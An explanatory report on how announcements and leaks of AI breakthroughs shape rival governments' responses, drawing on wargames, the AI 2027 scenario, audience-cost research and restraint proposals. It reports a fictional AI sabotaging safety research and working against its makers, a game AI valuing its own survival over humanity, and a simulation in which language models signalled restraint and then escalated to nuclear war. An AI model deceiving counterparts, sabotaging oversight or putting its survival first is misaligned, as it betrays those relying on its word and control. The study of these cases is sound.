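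So people competed less hard when they thought they might face a strong machine. The estimate combines people who were certain about the opponent with people who had heard there was an even chance of facing one, so it can't show whether certainty and uncertainty had different effects. No one discovered that an opponent had hidden its abilities. In an exploratory analysis, Ferraz and Houf found that the description mainly made people less likely to raise their bid when they were already ahead. It had no clear effect on how often they responded when behind, which is the position of the runner-up in an AI race. Bidders also couldn't stop the opponent from bidding, so the auction had no equivalent of a preventive attack.

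## What did leaks do, and how did fear of the public at home shape decisions?

The most detailed account of a leaked AI breakthrough is a work of fiction. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, as it uses AI to speed up its own AI research. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the story. But the leak is part of the story rather than the result of a game, so it isn't evidence of how often players leak secrets or what their rivals do next.

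One of the writers, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher whose group, the AI Futures Project, runs exercises of this kind. Players' accounts cover only a few sessions and contain little about leaks, but they describe what people did without a script.

### The leak in *AI 2027*

In the story, OpenBrain starts hiding its best work in January 2027. Its new system, Agent-2, triples the pace of its research. The company says it isn't releasing Agent-2 because the system is dangerous, but it mainly wants to use it for more research. A small team, the company's leaders and security staff, and a few dozen American officials know what Agent-2 can do. Chinese spies who have been inside the company for years also know, and China steals the system in February.

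The government then demands security clearances for OpenBrain's staff, and some people who worry about AI safety lose their jobs because they might become whistleblowers. Britain's AI safety institute had an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but the company counts only public releases as deployment, so the British government doesn't learn about its unreleased models.

In July, OpenBrain's American competitors begin to catch up and call for regulation to slow it down. OpenBrain responds by announcing that it has achieved AGI. It releases a cheap version of its newest system, Agent-3, and keeps the full version private. By September it also has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, including by sabotaging safety research, and describe their fears in an internal memo.

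A whistleblower gives the memo to the *New York Times* in October, and the public learns of Agent-4 for the first time. The newspaper reports that the secret AI is out of control, and that tests show it could help make biological weapons, manipulate people and do most white-collar jobs.

The article causes a huge backlash among Americans, who already distrusted AI, and Chinese and Russian propaganda bots encourage it. Congress subpoenas officials and company executives. One in five Americans now names AI as the country's most important problem. Allied governments are furious to learn that Washington has been keeping them quiet with glimpses of obsolete models. European leaders accuse the United States of creating a rogue AGI and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them.

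The White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. It considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest. It then tells the public that the company had been out of control and that the government has fixed the problem. The committee still has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, and the story splits here into one ending where the Americans slow down and another where they race on. Both endings follow from the same leak, so the writers evidently thought that public anger could fail to stop the project.

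### What was news to Beijing?

China learns less from the newspaper article than almost anyone else. It already runs a stolen copy of Agent-2, and its last spy passed on the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4 before American wiretaps exposed the spy in August. The article fills a gap of about two months in what Beijing knows. It surprises American voters, most of Congress and the allies much more.

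This may explain why China responds to the leak with diplomacy and propaganda. By August, Chinese leaders had already discussed action against Taiwan and another theft, and had unsuccessfully approached American diplomats about an arms control treaty. After the leak, many Americans and their allies want a pause too. The episode is therefore poor evidence of how a rival would respond if it first learned of a breakthrough from a leak.

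In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain also announces a new system in July, before the leak. Investors pour money into AI companies, while enthusiasts and sceptics argue about what the system can do. The summits and subpoenas come only after the leak in October. But the leak concerns a much stronger system that may be out of control, and the same facts might have caused nearly as much anger if OpenBrain had announced them itself.

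The July announcement may also have made the October reaction worse. OpenBrain had told the world about AGI while holding back its best system, and in August the White House gave its closest intelligence allies limited access to Agent-3. Those allies could reasonably have thought they knew roughly how capable OpenBrain's systems were. A partial disclosure like this calms people for a while, but if the rest comes out, they have less reason to believe the next disclosure.

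### What players did with their warnings

Steven Adler's *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk* (2025) describes an AI Futures Project session with about a dozen players. Roles included the American president, the president's chief of staff and one player representing the whole field of AI safety. Each round lasted half an hour and covered a few months, and the AI improved at the pace set out in *AI 2027*.

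Adler played the AI. Dice determined its values, and Adler's roll produced an AI that would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. The AI's values are therefore a kind of secret that other AI crisis games mostly lack. A government may not know its AI's values, in which case it can't choose whether to disclose them as it can with the AI's capabilities.

In another session, the Western countries' AI had good values, but the other players didn't know that. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it told them openly that it was holding back. They were horrified, because they assumed it was misaligned, meaning that it had goals its makers didn't intend. The AI's player explained afterwards that the AI had been trying to ensure a smooth transition. A rival government that hears an announcement from Washington or Beijing may likewise believe everything it says about the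 technology without knowing what the other side intends to do with it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, played OpenAI in a session of Kokotajlo's game at a conference in November 2024. In *AI 92 Behind the Curve*, he recalls that the company tried to take its worries about alignment to the president, but the person playing the president was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. He mentions no leak or public outcry. The game ended well only because the dice had given the AI excellent values. The players had also agreed on a pause, but Mowshowitz thought it was too loose to have worked.

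In Mowshowitz's game, a private warning to the president went nowhere, whereas in *AI 2027* the researchers brief a government committee on their fears after a newspaper has printed them. An insider whose private warning was ignored would have a reason to try the press. But one distracted player is weak evidence that presidents ignore private warnings, and Mowshowitz chose not to push harder because he thought OpenAI's real chief executive wouldn't have.

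Another session tested what a worried rival could achieve by speaking openly. China's leaders in this game were competent, feared that AI would wipe out humanity and would not accept American dominance. They wanted an international pause but had little to offer the United States, which was ahead. They failed to win over even economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose Washington. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, China and several other countries join the European summits within weeks of the leak. Evidence from inside an American company might persuade governments that would dismiss the same warning from Beijing. Or *AI 2027* may make a coalition against the United States look too easy, since attending a summit is much less risky than defying Washington.

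During one phase of that session, the leading company didn't release its best AI, and a single system with nearly half of the world's computing power was far ahead of every other. In another phase, the public had access to the most advanced AI, but this access made little difference to the outcome. Missiles also destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power, though nothing connects the strikes to an announcement or a leak.

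### Why a leak can be worse than an announcement

When a breakthrough leaks, a rival learns about both the breakthrough and the leader's attempt to hide it, so the rival has less reason to believe the leader's promises about how it will use its AI.

In the earlier example, the rival attacks if its belief exceeds a threshold, which is 0.8 when it trusts the leader's promises and 0.4 when it doesn't. With a belief of 0.7, it doesn't attack after a reassuring announcement, but it does after a leak that destroys its trust.

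This rival waits only if it is at least 86 per cent sure that the leader will keep its word, so a leak that lowers its confidence from 90 to 80 per cent is enough to make it attack. When a rival is already this close to attacking, even mildly embarrassing revelations could matter.

Leaks may also be easier to believe than a company's own claims, because researchers who write a worried memo to their managers have no obvious reason to exaggerate the system's power. A rival has to consider that its opponent planted the memo, but if the memo looks genuine, it may raise the rival's estimate of the danger more than a press release would. The memo may also give a one-sided picture, since whistleblowers are more likely to leak a memo about a system that is out of control than one about safeguards that are working.

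The comparison depends on what the rival expected, though. Governments often hide weapons from each other, and a rival that already assumed the leader was keeping secrets won't trust it much less after learning that it was. The loss of trust should be greatest when the leader had promised to be open, or had signed a treaty that the hidden work broke. The Intelligence Rising game in which China attacked Alphabet involved such a treaty violation, although the company revealed it by publishing its own research.

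A leak can also give the rival a reason to hold off. If voters and legislators in the leader's country are angry enough, they may stop the project without any help from abroad. Suppose the leak has raised the rival's belief to 0.7 and destroyed its trust, so that waiting is worth 15 and attacking is worth 30. Suppose also that a domestic backlash could halt the project, which would restore the value of waiting to 50. The rival does better to wait if it thinks the backlash has more than about a 43 per cent chance of succeeding. It also has reason to encourage the backlash, as the Chinese propaganda bots do in *AI 2027*. The leader's government might then treat its own critics as tools of a foreign power, which would make a halt less likely.

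### Can a project this large stay secret?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a leading country worried about leaks can't solve the problem by guarding its secrets better. They examine the case for an American race to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. For the sake of argument, they accept the assumptions of the race's supporters that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and put their own survival first. They then ask how a rival would behave.

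A rival that understood what artificial superintelligence (ASI) could do and expected to lose the race would see the American project as a threat to its existence, mainly because ASI might disable the rival's nuclear deterrent. It would have to act before the ASI was ready, perhaps by hacking or bombing data centres and chip factories, and might gamble that a limited attack wouldn't lead to a nuclear exchange. The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what was coming, but the case for racing assumes that they do. It could also avoid the danger if its rivals thought they might still win, but then the race would be close and the Americans might lose. The remaining option is to hide the project, which Katzke and Futerman call "likely impossible given the scale required".

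The weak point in this argument is that a project's scale may reveal that it exists but not how far it has got. Satellite photos can show an enormous data centre, but not whether the AI inside has just made a breakthrough. Katzke and Futerman expect an ASI project to be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. In *AI 2027* it isn't, because the company building superintelligence also sells AI assistants to the public and divides its computing power between the two. If real projects look like that, a rival would need spies or inspectors to know when to worry.

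In AI Futures' *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Kokotajlo gives reasons to think that at least some secrets would last. He estimates that an AI company typically has a new capability for about three to nine months before the public hears of it, and he expects leaders to keep AGI secret for longer. Companies are likely to confine knowledge of their best systems to smaller groups, and fewer people need to be involved as AI takes over the research. Even a few months of secrecy could be enough to hide a large advance. In the faster ending of *AI 2027*, only nine months separate an AI that can replace the best human programmers from one that far exceeds people at everything.

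Kokotajlo, like Katzke and Futerman, expects the Chinese Communist Party to find out about secret AGI work anyway. The Manhattan Project hid its work from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding, but Soviet spies got in, and Stalin knew more about the bomb than Congress did. If AGI followed this pattern, secrecy would keep the leading country's citizens from objecting but wouldn't remove the danger of an attack. Katzke and Futerman also worry that a race would encourage governments to work in secret and without public input, which would help a few people gain enormous power at home.

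Kokotajlo used to think that announcing progress towards AGI would make rivals race harder, but now expects them to race about as hard as they can regardless. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo helped to write, only partly supports the newer view. In the story, China's leader distrusts software companies and holds back from a big AI programme until the middle of 2026, when hawks in the Party warn that China can't keep ignoring the race. News of American progress speeds China up at that point. By August 2027, China has put almost all its computing power into the effort, and another announcement could hardly make it go faster. Kokotajlo's newer view therefore seems right for the last stage of a race but doubtful for the early ones. It also covers only how fast a rival builds its own AI. A rival already going as fast as it can might respond to bad news by attacking.

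Kokotajlo proposes a compromise between secrecy and publishing everything. Companies would keep the trained models secure but tell the public what their best internal systems can do. They would also let at least ten thousand outside researchers test these systems under close monitoring. A whistleblower would have much less to reveal, and a leak would be less of a shock. The drawback is that some of these researchers might work for foreign intelligence services. If Kokotajlo is right about existing spies, though, they would add little to what those services already know.

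### Keeping the public calm

Fear of the public is one of the main reasons Kokotajlo expects companies to hide AGI. Their leaders would worry about a backlash, chaos and being shut down. They would probably still tell the president, because a president who learned of the project from a leak might close it, while one who already knew would see the whistleblower as a traitor.

In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the president knows about OpenBrain's work from early on, but after the leak the White House publicly blames the company and takes more control of it. The White House knows even before the leak that AI is deeply unpopular. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market and then concentrates on beating China. At this stage, fear of voters affects what the government says and spends at home but doesn't slow the race. The leak makes that fear much stronger,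 but the government still looks first for a way to show that someone responsible is in charge.

RAND's exercises offer some evidence from people with government experience. In the Robot Insurgency scenario, hackers seize vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Participants don't know who is responsible until a week later in the scenario, when they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now spreading around the world and taking over factories.

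Smith and colleagues report that participants in two of the four runs chose to discuss how the public would respond. After the first briefing, they wanted to prevent a panic that would interfere with the response they preferred. After the second, they tried to anticipate how people might help themselves against the AI. RAND's analysts concluded that the government would need a way to track the public's mood and how threatened people felt.

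The change between the two briefings makes sense. While officials thought they were dealing with an ordinary attacker, they could treat the public mainly as a possible nuisance. Once the threat was inside machines all over the country, what millions of people did with those machines became part of the defence. Switching off an infected robot would help, but disconnecting the wrong equipment at a water plant might do more harm than the AI. Participants in all four runs wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do it well and were unsure how badly emergency measures would disrupt the economy. These are good reasons to tell people exactly what to switch off.

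The other two groups may have cared too, but they had little time to work out who was behind the attack and what to do about it, and the scenario's main questions weren't about public opinion. The finding shows that people raised the subject without much prompting. It doesn't show whether fear of panic affected their choice of policy.

### Whom to warn, and about what

RAND exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France produced more practical advice about what to tell people. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government had publicly backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. Participants found specific, practical information for those most at risk more useful than broad warnings or silence.

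The participants thought the most useful message to a hospital would explain which software to repair first. A broad warning that a powerful AI is helping criminals would frighten staff without telling them what to do, and silence would leave the hospital exposed. This seems sensible, but nobody tested it by sending different messages to real hospitals, and it may not apply to all news about AI. A government that announced AGI might have no specific advice to give, because it might not yet know who would be in danger.

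Specific advice can also reveal secrets. If a government has built an AI that finds flaws in power station software and then tells every operator to fix one flaw, a rival may guess that an AI found it. Spreading the advice widely protects more people but reveals more. Participants faced a similar choice when they debated whether to share intelligence about the threat only with a small group of trusted allies or more broadly, including with possible adversaries.

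The officials also had little independent knowledge to pass on, because they couldn't reliably test FlowGPT themselves and depended on what its developer chose to share, which might be biased. Such a government can't confidently say who is most at risk, so it may give the vague warnings that participants found less useful. Participants wanted their own experts to evaluate AI risks. RAND suggests that governments could also use public funding and contracts as leverage to get more information from developers.

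The players also had a political reason to hesitate. Their government had promoted FlowGPT as a national champion, so acting against its developer meant admitting a failure and turning on a valuable company. Ministers in a real crisis might say they were withholding information to avoid panic when they were also trying to avoid blame. Outsiders, and perhaps the ministers themselves, would find it hard to tell the two motives apart.

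### Did anyone actually panic?

None of these accounts describes players seeing a panic, meaning frightened people making the danger worse by how they act. In the RAND exercises, the public existed only in discussion, so participants could worry about a bank run or a rush to leave Los Angeles but could not start one. Mowshowitz's game had a player for America's allies, and Adler's had one for the AI safety field, but neither account mentions anyone playing ordinary voters.

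The public in *AI 2027* is more angry than panicked. People turn against the technology, legislators demand documents and OpenBrain's employees protest to protect their chief executive. These reactions are normal political opposition, though they can be inconvenient for a government that wants to race, and some may rest on mistaken beliefs or foreign propaganda. A government that calls them panic may convince itself to hide information that voters have good reason to want.

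The game that came closest to including a public that acted for itself was an AGI wargame played by 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement in Warsaw in September 2025. *AGI × Animals Wargame* reports that campaigners who tried to mobilise large numbers of people struggled under political crackdowns, and that governments' fear of public unrest while war threatened overshadowed the campaigners' aims. The players were activists, though, and may have been more inclined than officials would be to expect governments to suppress protest.

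The absence of panic in these games is weak evidence that the public would stay calm. Most of the games had no way for a panic to happen, and a player told to represent the public could only guess how millions of people would behave. The games support the narrower claim that experienced officials worry about panic even when none has occurred in the exercise.

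## Can public statements bind the side that makes them and reassure the other?

A leader who announces an AI breakthrough can promise in the same speech not to use it against anyone. The promise requires no sacrifice, so a government that planned to dominate its rivals would make it too. Rivals have more reason to believe a costly signal, meaning a statement or act whose consequences would deter a side that didn't mean it.

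*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders can tie their hands by making a public commitment, so that they suffer politically at home if they back down. This political harm is known as an audience cost. Leaders can also sink costs by doing something expensive straight away, such as mobilising troops. Audience costs arise only if leaders break their commitment, whereas sunk costs can't be recovered whatever they do next.

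*Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025) traces the idea that public statements can bind the side that makes them to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to work out how the United States could credibly threaten war to defend its interests around the world. Much of the later research is also about threats. The leader in an AI race instead has to convince a weaker rival that it won't attack.

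### Four kinds of costly signal

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, classifies signals by whether the sender pays now or later, and by whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. This adds two kinds of cost, instalment and reducible, to Fearon's. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost, but the yearly bill for guarding and maintaining the base is an instalment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost because a government pays for them now but recovers some of the money through lower losses if it carries out its threat to fight.

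CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied all four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner.

| Signal | When the sender pays | Can the sender avoid or recover the cost? | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, by keeping its word | Publicly promising to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building large test facilities |
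| Instalment costs | Later | No | Keeping account of the AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Partly, depending on what it does next | Investing in AI models that people can interpret more easily |

Some of these examples would be weak evidence of a country's intentions towards a rival. A government worried about accidents would build test facilities whatever its intentions towards China, so China would learn from them that Washington cares about safety, but not that it will leave China alone.

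An expensive signal can also make its sender stronger. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money but also improves the odds of winning a war. Similarly, a government that buys a huge number of chips for safety testing can also use them to train its next model, so a rival could reasonably find the purchase more alarming than reassuring.

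Quek's experiments suggest that a small cost often does not make a signal more credible. For three of the four kinds of cost, people found a signal more credible only when the cost was high. Reducible costs were the exception, since even low ones improved credibility. A promise that would mildly embarrass a president if broken may therefore be no more credible to a rival than one that would cause no embarrassment.

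### Do voters punish leaders who back down?

Historical evidence on audience costs is hard to find because leaders who expect voters to punish them for backing down try to avoid having to back down. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by presenting invented crises in opinion surveys.

*The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) summarises one of these experiments, in which 1,127 American adults read about a country invading its neighbour. Half read that the US president stayed out of it, and the others read that the president made a threat but didn't carry it out. The invasion succeeded in both versions. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49 per cent disapproved of how the president had handled the crisis, compared with 33 per cent of the other group. The audience cost was therefore 16 percentage points (95 per cent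 interval 10 to 22).

Politicians seem to expect such a reaction. In 2006, Tomz and three students described a similar crisis to 47 British members of parliament and asked how voters would respond. Of those told that the prime minister had made an empty threat, 59 per cent predicted that most voters would disapprove, compared with 15 per cent of those told that the prime minister had stayed out. The groups were small, but the 44-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

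These results show that backing down hurts a leader, but not that it hurts enough to make the leader fight. A leader would fight only if backing down hurt more than going to war, and Trager points out in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that Tomz didn't compare the two.

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. One reason is that leaders rarely commit themselves clearly. The Eisenhower administration, for example, left itself a loophole by promising to answer aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". Leaders can later say that the threat didn't cover what the opponent did, or that a minor measure fulfilled it. Voters also cared more about the policy than about consistency. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished its leader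 for failing to carry out a threat.

The two sets of findings are compatible. Tomz measured what happens when a president makes a threat and plainly fails to carry it out, and Snyder and Borghard found that leaders seldom let this happen. A rival should therefore pay close attention to the wording of a promise about AI, since a vague promise is easy to abandon unnoticed.

It is less clear that voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) doubt that Americans would object to a president breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States gained from it. But they also cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei that found audience costs can make reassurances credible. Voters may not impose those costs, however, when breaking the promise has just made their country the most powerful in history.

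### A president promises a pause

Suppose the American president announces that a US company has built AGI and promises that nobody will deploy it for six months while experts test it. The announcement confirms a breakthrough that Chinese leaders may have only suspected. It will reassure them overall only if the promise calms them more than the news alarms them.

They could easily check whether the company had released the system to the public. They would find it much harder to tell whether American intelligence agencies were using it on classified networks, or whether the company was using it to build a better one. The company in *AI 2027* used its unreleased systems this way and counted only public releases as deployment. Under that definition, the president could technically keep the promise while the American lead grew every week.

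The president might invite foreign experts to inspect the system. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would then need to be confident that the inspected system was harmless to it and that no other powerful system existed. To rule out other systems, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across the United States. Their tests of the known system could also quickly go out of date, because anyone who holds the trained model can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests.

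The promise binds the president more strongly when cheating is more likely to be exposed. Suppose the president would gain 30 from secretly using the system during the pause, but lose 60 if exposed. If the chance of exposure is 20 per cent, the expected loss is only 12, so the president has a reason to cheat. If inspections raise the chance to 80 per cent, the expected loss is 48 and the president does better to keep the promise. An audience cost does little unless the audience has some way to find out about the cheating. Inspectors, a free press and potential whistleblowers can all help with this.

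The political damage from exposure also depends on what voters wanted. If most of them feared AI and welcomed the pause, they would be furious about an early deployment. Snyder and Borghard would call this anger about the policy rather than about the broken promise, but the difference needn't matter to Beijing as long as the president fears the anger. If most voters feared China more, breaking the promise might be popular. The president could also use a familiar loophole, such as saying that a limited military trial didn't count as deployment.

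Chinese leaders would have to judge all this from abroad. According to Snyder and Borghard, authoritarian governments that receive threats from democracies don't see audience costs as the theory assumes, and there is no obvious reason they would understand promises better. They may also misjudge how vulnerable their own leader looks to Americans. When Tomz asked British politicians who was more likely to lose power after backing down in a military confrontation, 46 per cent chose the leader of a democracy and 32 per cent chose a dictator. Some argued that dictators rely on looking strong and have nobody to share the blame with. A Chinese leader's public promises could therefore be binding too, even without elections.

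Now suppose the president ends the speech by promising that America will win the AI race. Four months later, US intelligence reports that a Chinese company is only weeks from AGI. The president must either end the pause early or risk losing the race. Snyder and Borghard found audience costs in only a few cases, and in those the public had already wanted a tough policy. The promise to win would therefore probably be harder to break than the promise to pause.

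From the day of the speech, Chinese leaders could expect the pause to last only as long as their own companies seemed well behind, which would give them a reason to hide any progress. American officials, knowing this, would have less reason to trust reports that China was behind. If China's leader had also promised the Chinese public victory, neither government could easily slow down. Snyder and Borghard describe a similar danger in Fearon's earlier work on threats, where two leaders who lock themselves into their positions before learning which of them is more determined can end up at war.

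A safer speech would leave out the promise of victory and define deployment to include secret and internal use. The president could also say that the pause will continue as long as China pauses too and accepts the same inspections. The president could then end the pause honourably if China cheated, and China would have some control over how long the pause lasts. But either side could also use the condition as an excuse to quit by accusing the other of cheating, and in Intelligence Rising at least one capable team usually cheated on agreements to slow down.

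### Promising not to dominate

A pause is temporary, and a rival may worry most about what the leader will do after it ends. Patell and Guest therefore ask how the United States could convince others that it would never use AI to threaten their survival, even if it had a decisive advantage. They call this policy "restraint".

They see two main difficulties. First, AI may make today's penalties trivial. A $500 billion fine would hurt now, but it might mean little to a country whose economy AI had made many times larger. Other countries might also no longer be able to punish it. Second, intentions change. A new president may not share the old one's views, and even the same president may become more aggressive once domination looks easy.

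A simple version of their model shows why some costly signals fail. Suppose dominating China is worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and that either would lose 20 from a Chinese preventive attack. If breaking a public promise means losing 30, the aggressive government will make the promise, wait until it has a decisive advantage and then break it for a net gain of 70. If breaking it means losing more than 100, even the aggressive government will keep its word, so China can rely on the promise without knowing which kind of government made it.

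Sunk costs work badly as signals here. A restrained government would give up as much as 20 to prevent the attack, because that is all it would lose if attacked. An aggressive government would give up as much as 120, because peace also gives it the chance to dominate China. An aggressive government would therefore make any gesture that a restrained one would, so China learns nothing from seeing it.

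Patell and Guest propose several measures that the United States could start on soon, and they expect that it would need to combine them:

- **Diplomacy.** Regular talks can renew reassurances as officials change, and can help Washington find out whether China is considering an attack. But private assurances are cheap, and they reveal little about what a government would do with far more power.
- **Rules for AI systems.** Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Training doesn't reliably make models follow such rules, though. A model that did follow them might still help to invent a weapon, or to build a successor without the rules.
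- **Appointments.** The president could give key military posts to people with a record of restraint. Foreign governments might not notice, or might doubt that these people would stay restrained.
- **Oversight of secret weapons.** The Pentagon could stop limiting reports on its most secret AI-derived weapons to a handful of members of Congress. However, announcing this change might suggest to rivals that such weapons were on the way.
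- **War powers.** Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, but it would have to write the law carefully. A 2014 bill covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Exceptions in the law on covert action could also let a president keep Congress uninformed indefinitely.

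Most of these measures work by giving Americans more opportunities to object. They would make breaking a promise slower and more embarrassing, but the delay and embarrassment probably wouldn't outweigh the gains from world domination.

Patell and Guest also describe three more drastic ideas, which they admit the United States is very unlikely to accept today. In the first, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This is a reducible cost, and the United States could leave the chips there indefinitely without losing the use of them. But nobody knows how many chips would be enough. The United States might also retake them by force, though it would then have to strike the host and the rival at the same time, which is harder than attacking the rival alone.

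The second idea is to build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Such weapons would have to make up a large share of the American arsenal, or China would worry about the rest. The United States would also have an incentive to fake an attack to unlock them, and China to hide a real one to keep them locked. A lock that stops a missile from working over Chinese territory would be simpler, since it would depend only on the missile's location.

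The third is an automatic punishment, such as a switch that would cut off power to important military data centres if sensors detected an American first strike. Patell and Guest compare this to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A false alarm could do enormous damage, and a rival might try to trigger one. The United States could also build new AI systems that the switch didn't control.

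Despite these weaknesses, Patell and Guest think restraint could work if rivals are unsure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage or would want to use it against them. The earlier attack-threshold example supports this. When the chance of a decisive advantage was 70 per cent, the rival had to be 86 per cent sure that the leader would keep its word, but when the chance was 50 per cent, it had to be only 40 per cent sure. Restraint might also have to last only until the rival caught up.

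By this argument, announcing a breakthrough removes some of the uncertainty that makes restraint work, so a government that wants others to believe its promises should put these measures in place before it has a breakthrough to announce. Legislators are also more likely to accept limits on a weapon that doesn't exist yet than to give up one they already have.

### How AI models kept their word

Payne's nuclear simulation let AI models signal one thing and do another, so what leaders announced can be compared directly with what they did. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for 329 turns in total. Their possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

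Actions matched signals about 70 per cent of the time overall. Claude and GPT-5.2 matched theirs in 72 to 75 per cent of cases, and Gemini in only half. Claude's record depended on how far it had escalated:

| Claude's action | Matched its signal | Milder than its signal | More aggressive than its signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low escalation | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| Middle | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| High | 40% | 0% | 60% |

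Payne interprets this as a strategy of building trust while the stakes were low and exploiting it later. The pattern may partly result from how Payne sorted the data. If a model's actions differed from its signals at random, its most aggressive actions would still tend to exceed what it had announced, and its mildest actions would rarely do so. Whatever the cause, an opponent that had come to rely on Claude's signals in the early turns would have been badly prepared for the later ones.

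GPT-5.2 had the opposite problem. In games without a deadline, it signalled restraint and acted with restraint, and its opponents believed it. They responded by escalating, and it lost all four of these games against other models. In games with a deadline, it became far more aggressive and won six out of eight. In one of these, it spent 18 turns signalling stronger action than it took, then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes, which the program's accident rule turned into all-out war. Its opponent, Gemini, had expected a conventional attack because GPT-5.2 had so often failed to follow through.

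Payne concludes that credible restraint can invite aggression, which would make it harder for a country leading in AI to calm its rivals with promises. But this result was largely due to the rules of the simulation. Whichever side escalated further in a turn gained territory, and a side with enough territory won, so the rules nearly guaranteed that restraint would lose territory. GPT-5.2's restraint also meant giving way in a dispute, whereas a country leading in AI could promise not to attack and still defend itself.

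Models in these games also faced little penalty for breaking their word. There were no voters, legislators or allies to punish them, only an opponent that would remember. Each side saw the other's signal only after both had acted, so a signal could not calm an opponent that was about to attack. The simulation is therefore evidence about reputation and non-binding statements rather than binding promises.

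The effects of being believed also differed greatly depending on what a model had led its opponent to believe. Opponents usually rated both Claude and GPT-5.2 as credible, but two copies of Claude fought their game to a finish in seven turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and neither used a nuclear weapon.

### Would people do the same?

Lamparth and colleagues tested how closely language models imitate people in a crisis. They recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams for a game in which they advised the US president during a confrontation with China near Taiwan. The researchers had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams in the same game. Over two moves, each team could choose from 21 actions, such as holding fire, using a new AI weapon or increasing defence production.

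GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the human teams did. GPT-4 matched the teams on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine. A match means that Lamparth and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, so the models may have differed from people on more actions than these counts show. All three models were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon choose targets.

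In the second move, some teams faced a China that wanted to escalate and others a China that wanted to keep things as they were. This difference changed what both the human teams and the teams simulated by models did. The human teams' choices didn't depend measurably on the AI weapon's accuracy or its crew's training. This modestly supports the idea that reassurance could influence a real government, if the government believed it. However, the teams learned China's aims from the scenario and didn't have to decide whether to trust a Chinese promise.

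The models were much worse at representing different kinds of people. Lamparth and colleagues found no significant change in behaviour even when they told a model the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. In Payne's games, too, each model kept its own style whichever of the two national leaders it played. So a model playing a cautious president may mostly show its own habits. This makes such simulations a poor way to study one of Patell and Guest's main worries, that a new leader might abandon a predecessor's promise.

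The age of the models is a further problem. Lamparth and colleagues published their latest results in October 2024, using models from 2022 to 2024, while Payne's three models all came out in 2025. Newer models do not necessarily behave more like people, since GPT-3.5, the oldest in the comparison, matched the experts on the most actions. Developers have since replaced Payne's models, and the new ones' actions may match their statements more or less often.

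Lamparth and colleagues didn't ask anyone to make a promise and then decide whether to keep it, so their comparison can't show whether people would break their word as often as Payne's models did. Real leaders also have advisers who remember what they said in public. If a president broke a promise, one adviser might threaten to resign and another might leak the breach. When the language models simulated a team's discussion, the players hardly disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues describe as "farcical harmony".

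## How have governments reacted to real announcements of AI advances?

Unlike games, real announcements show how governments act when they have something to lose. But they are harder to interpret because other events happen at the same time and officials rarely explain their decisions in full.

The closest real equivalent to a disclosed breakthrough came on 7 April 2026, when the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model it would not release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations access to the model so they could fix their software before someone else built a similar one.

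Outsiders could check part of this. Anthropic described several flaws that programmers had already fixed, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. For many unfixed flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a text and changes if the text changes. Once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company had those details in April. A matching code doesn't prove that the model found the flaw without human help.

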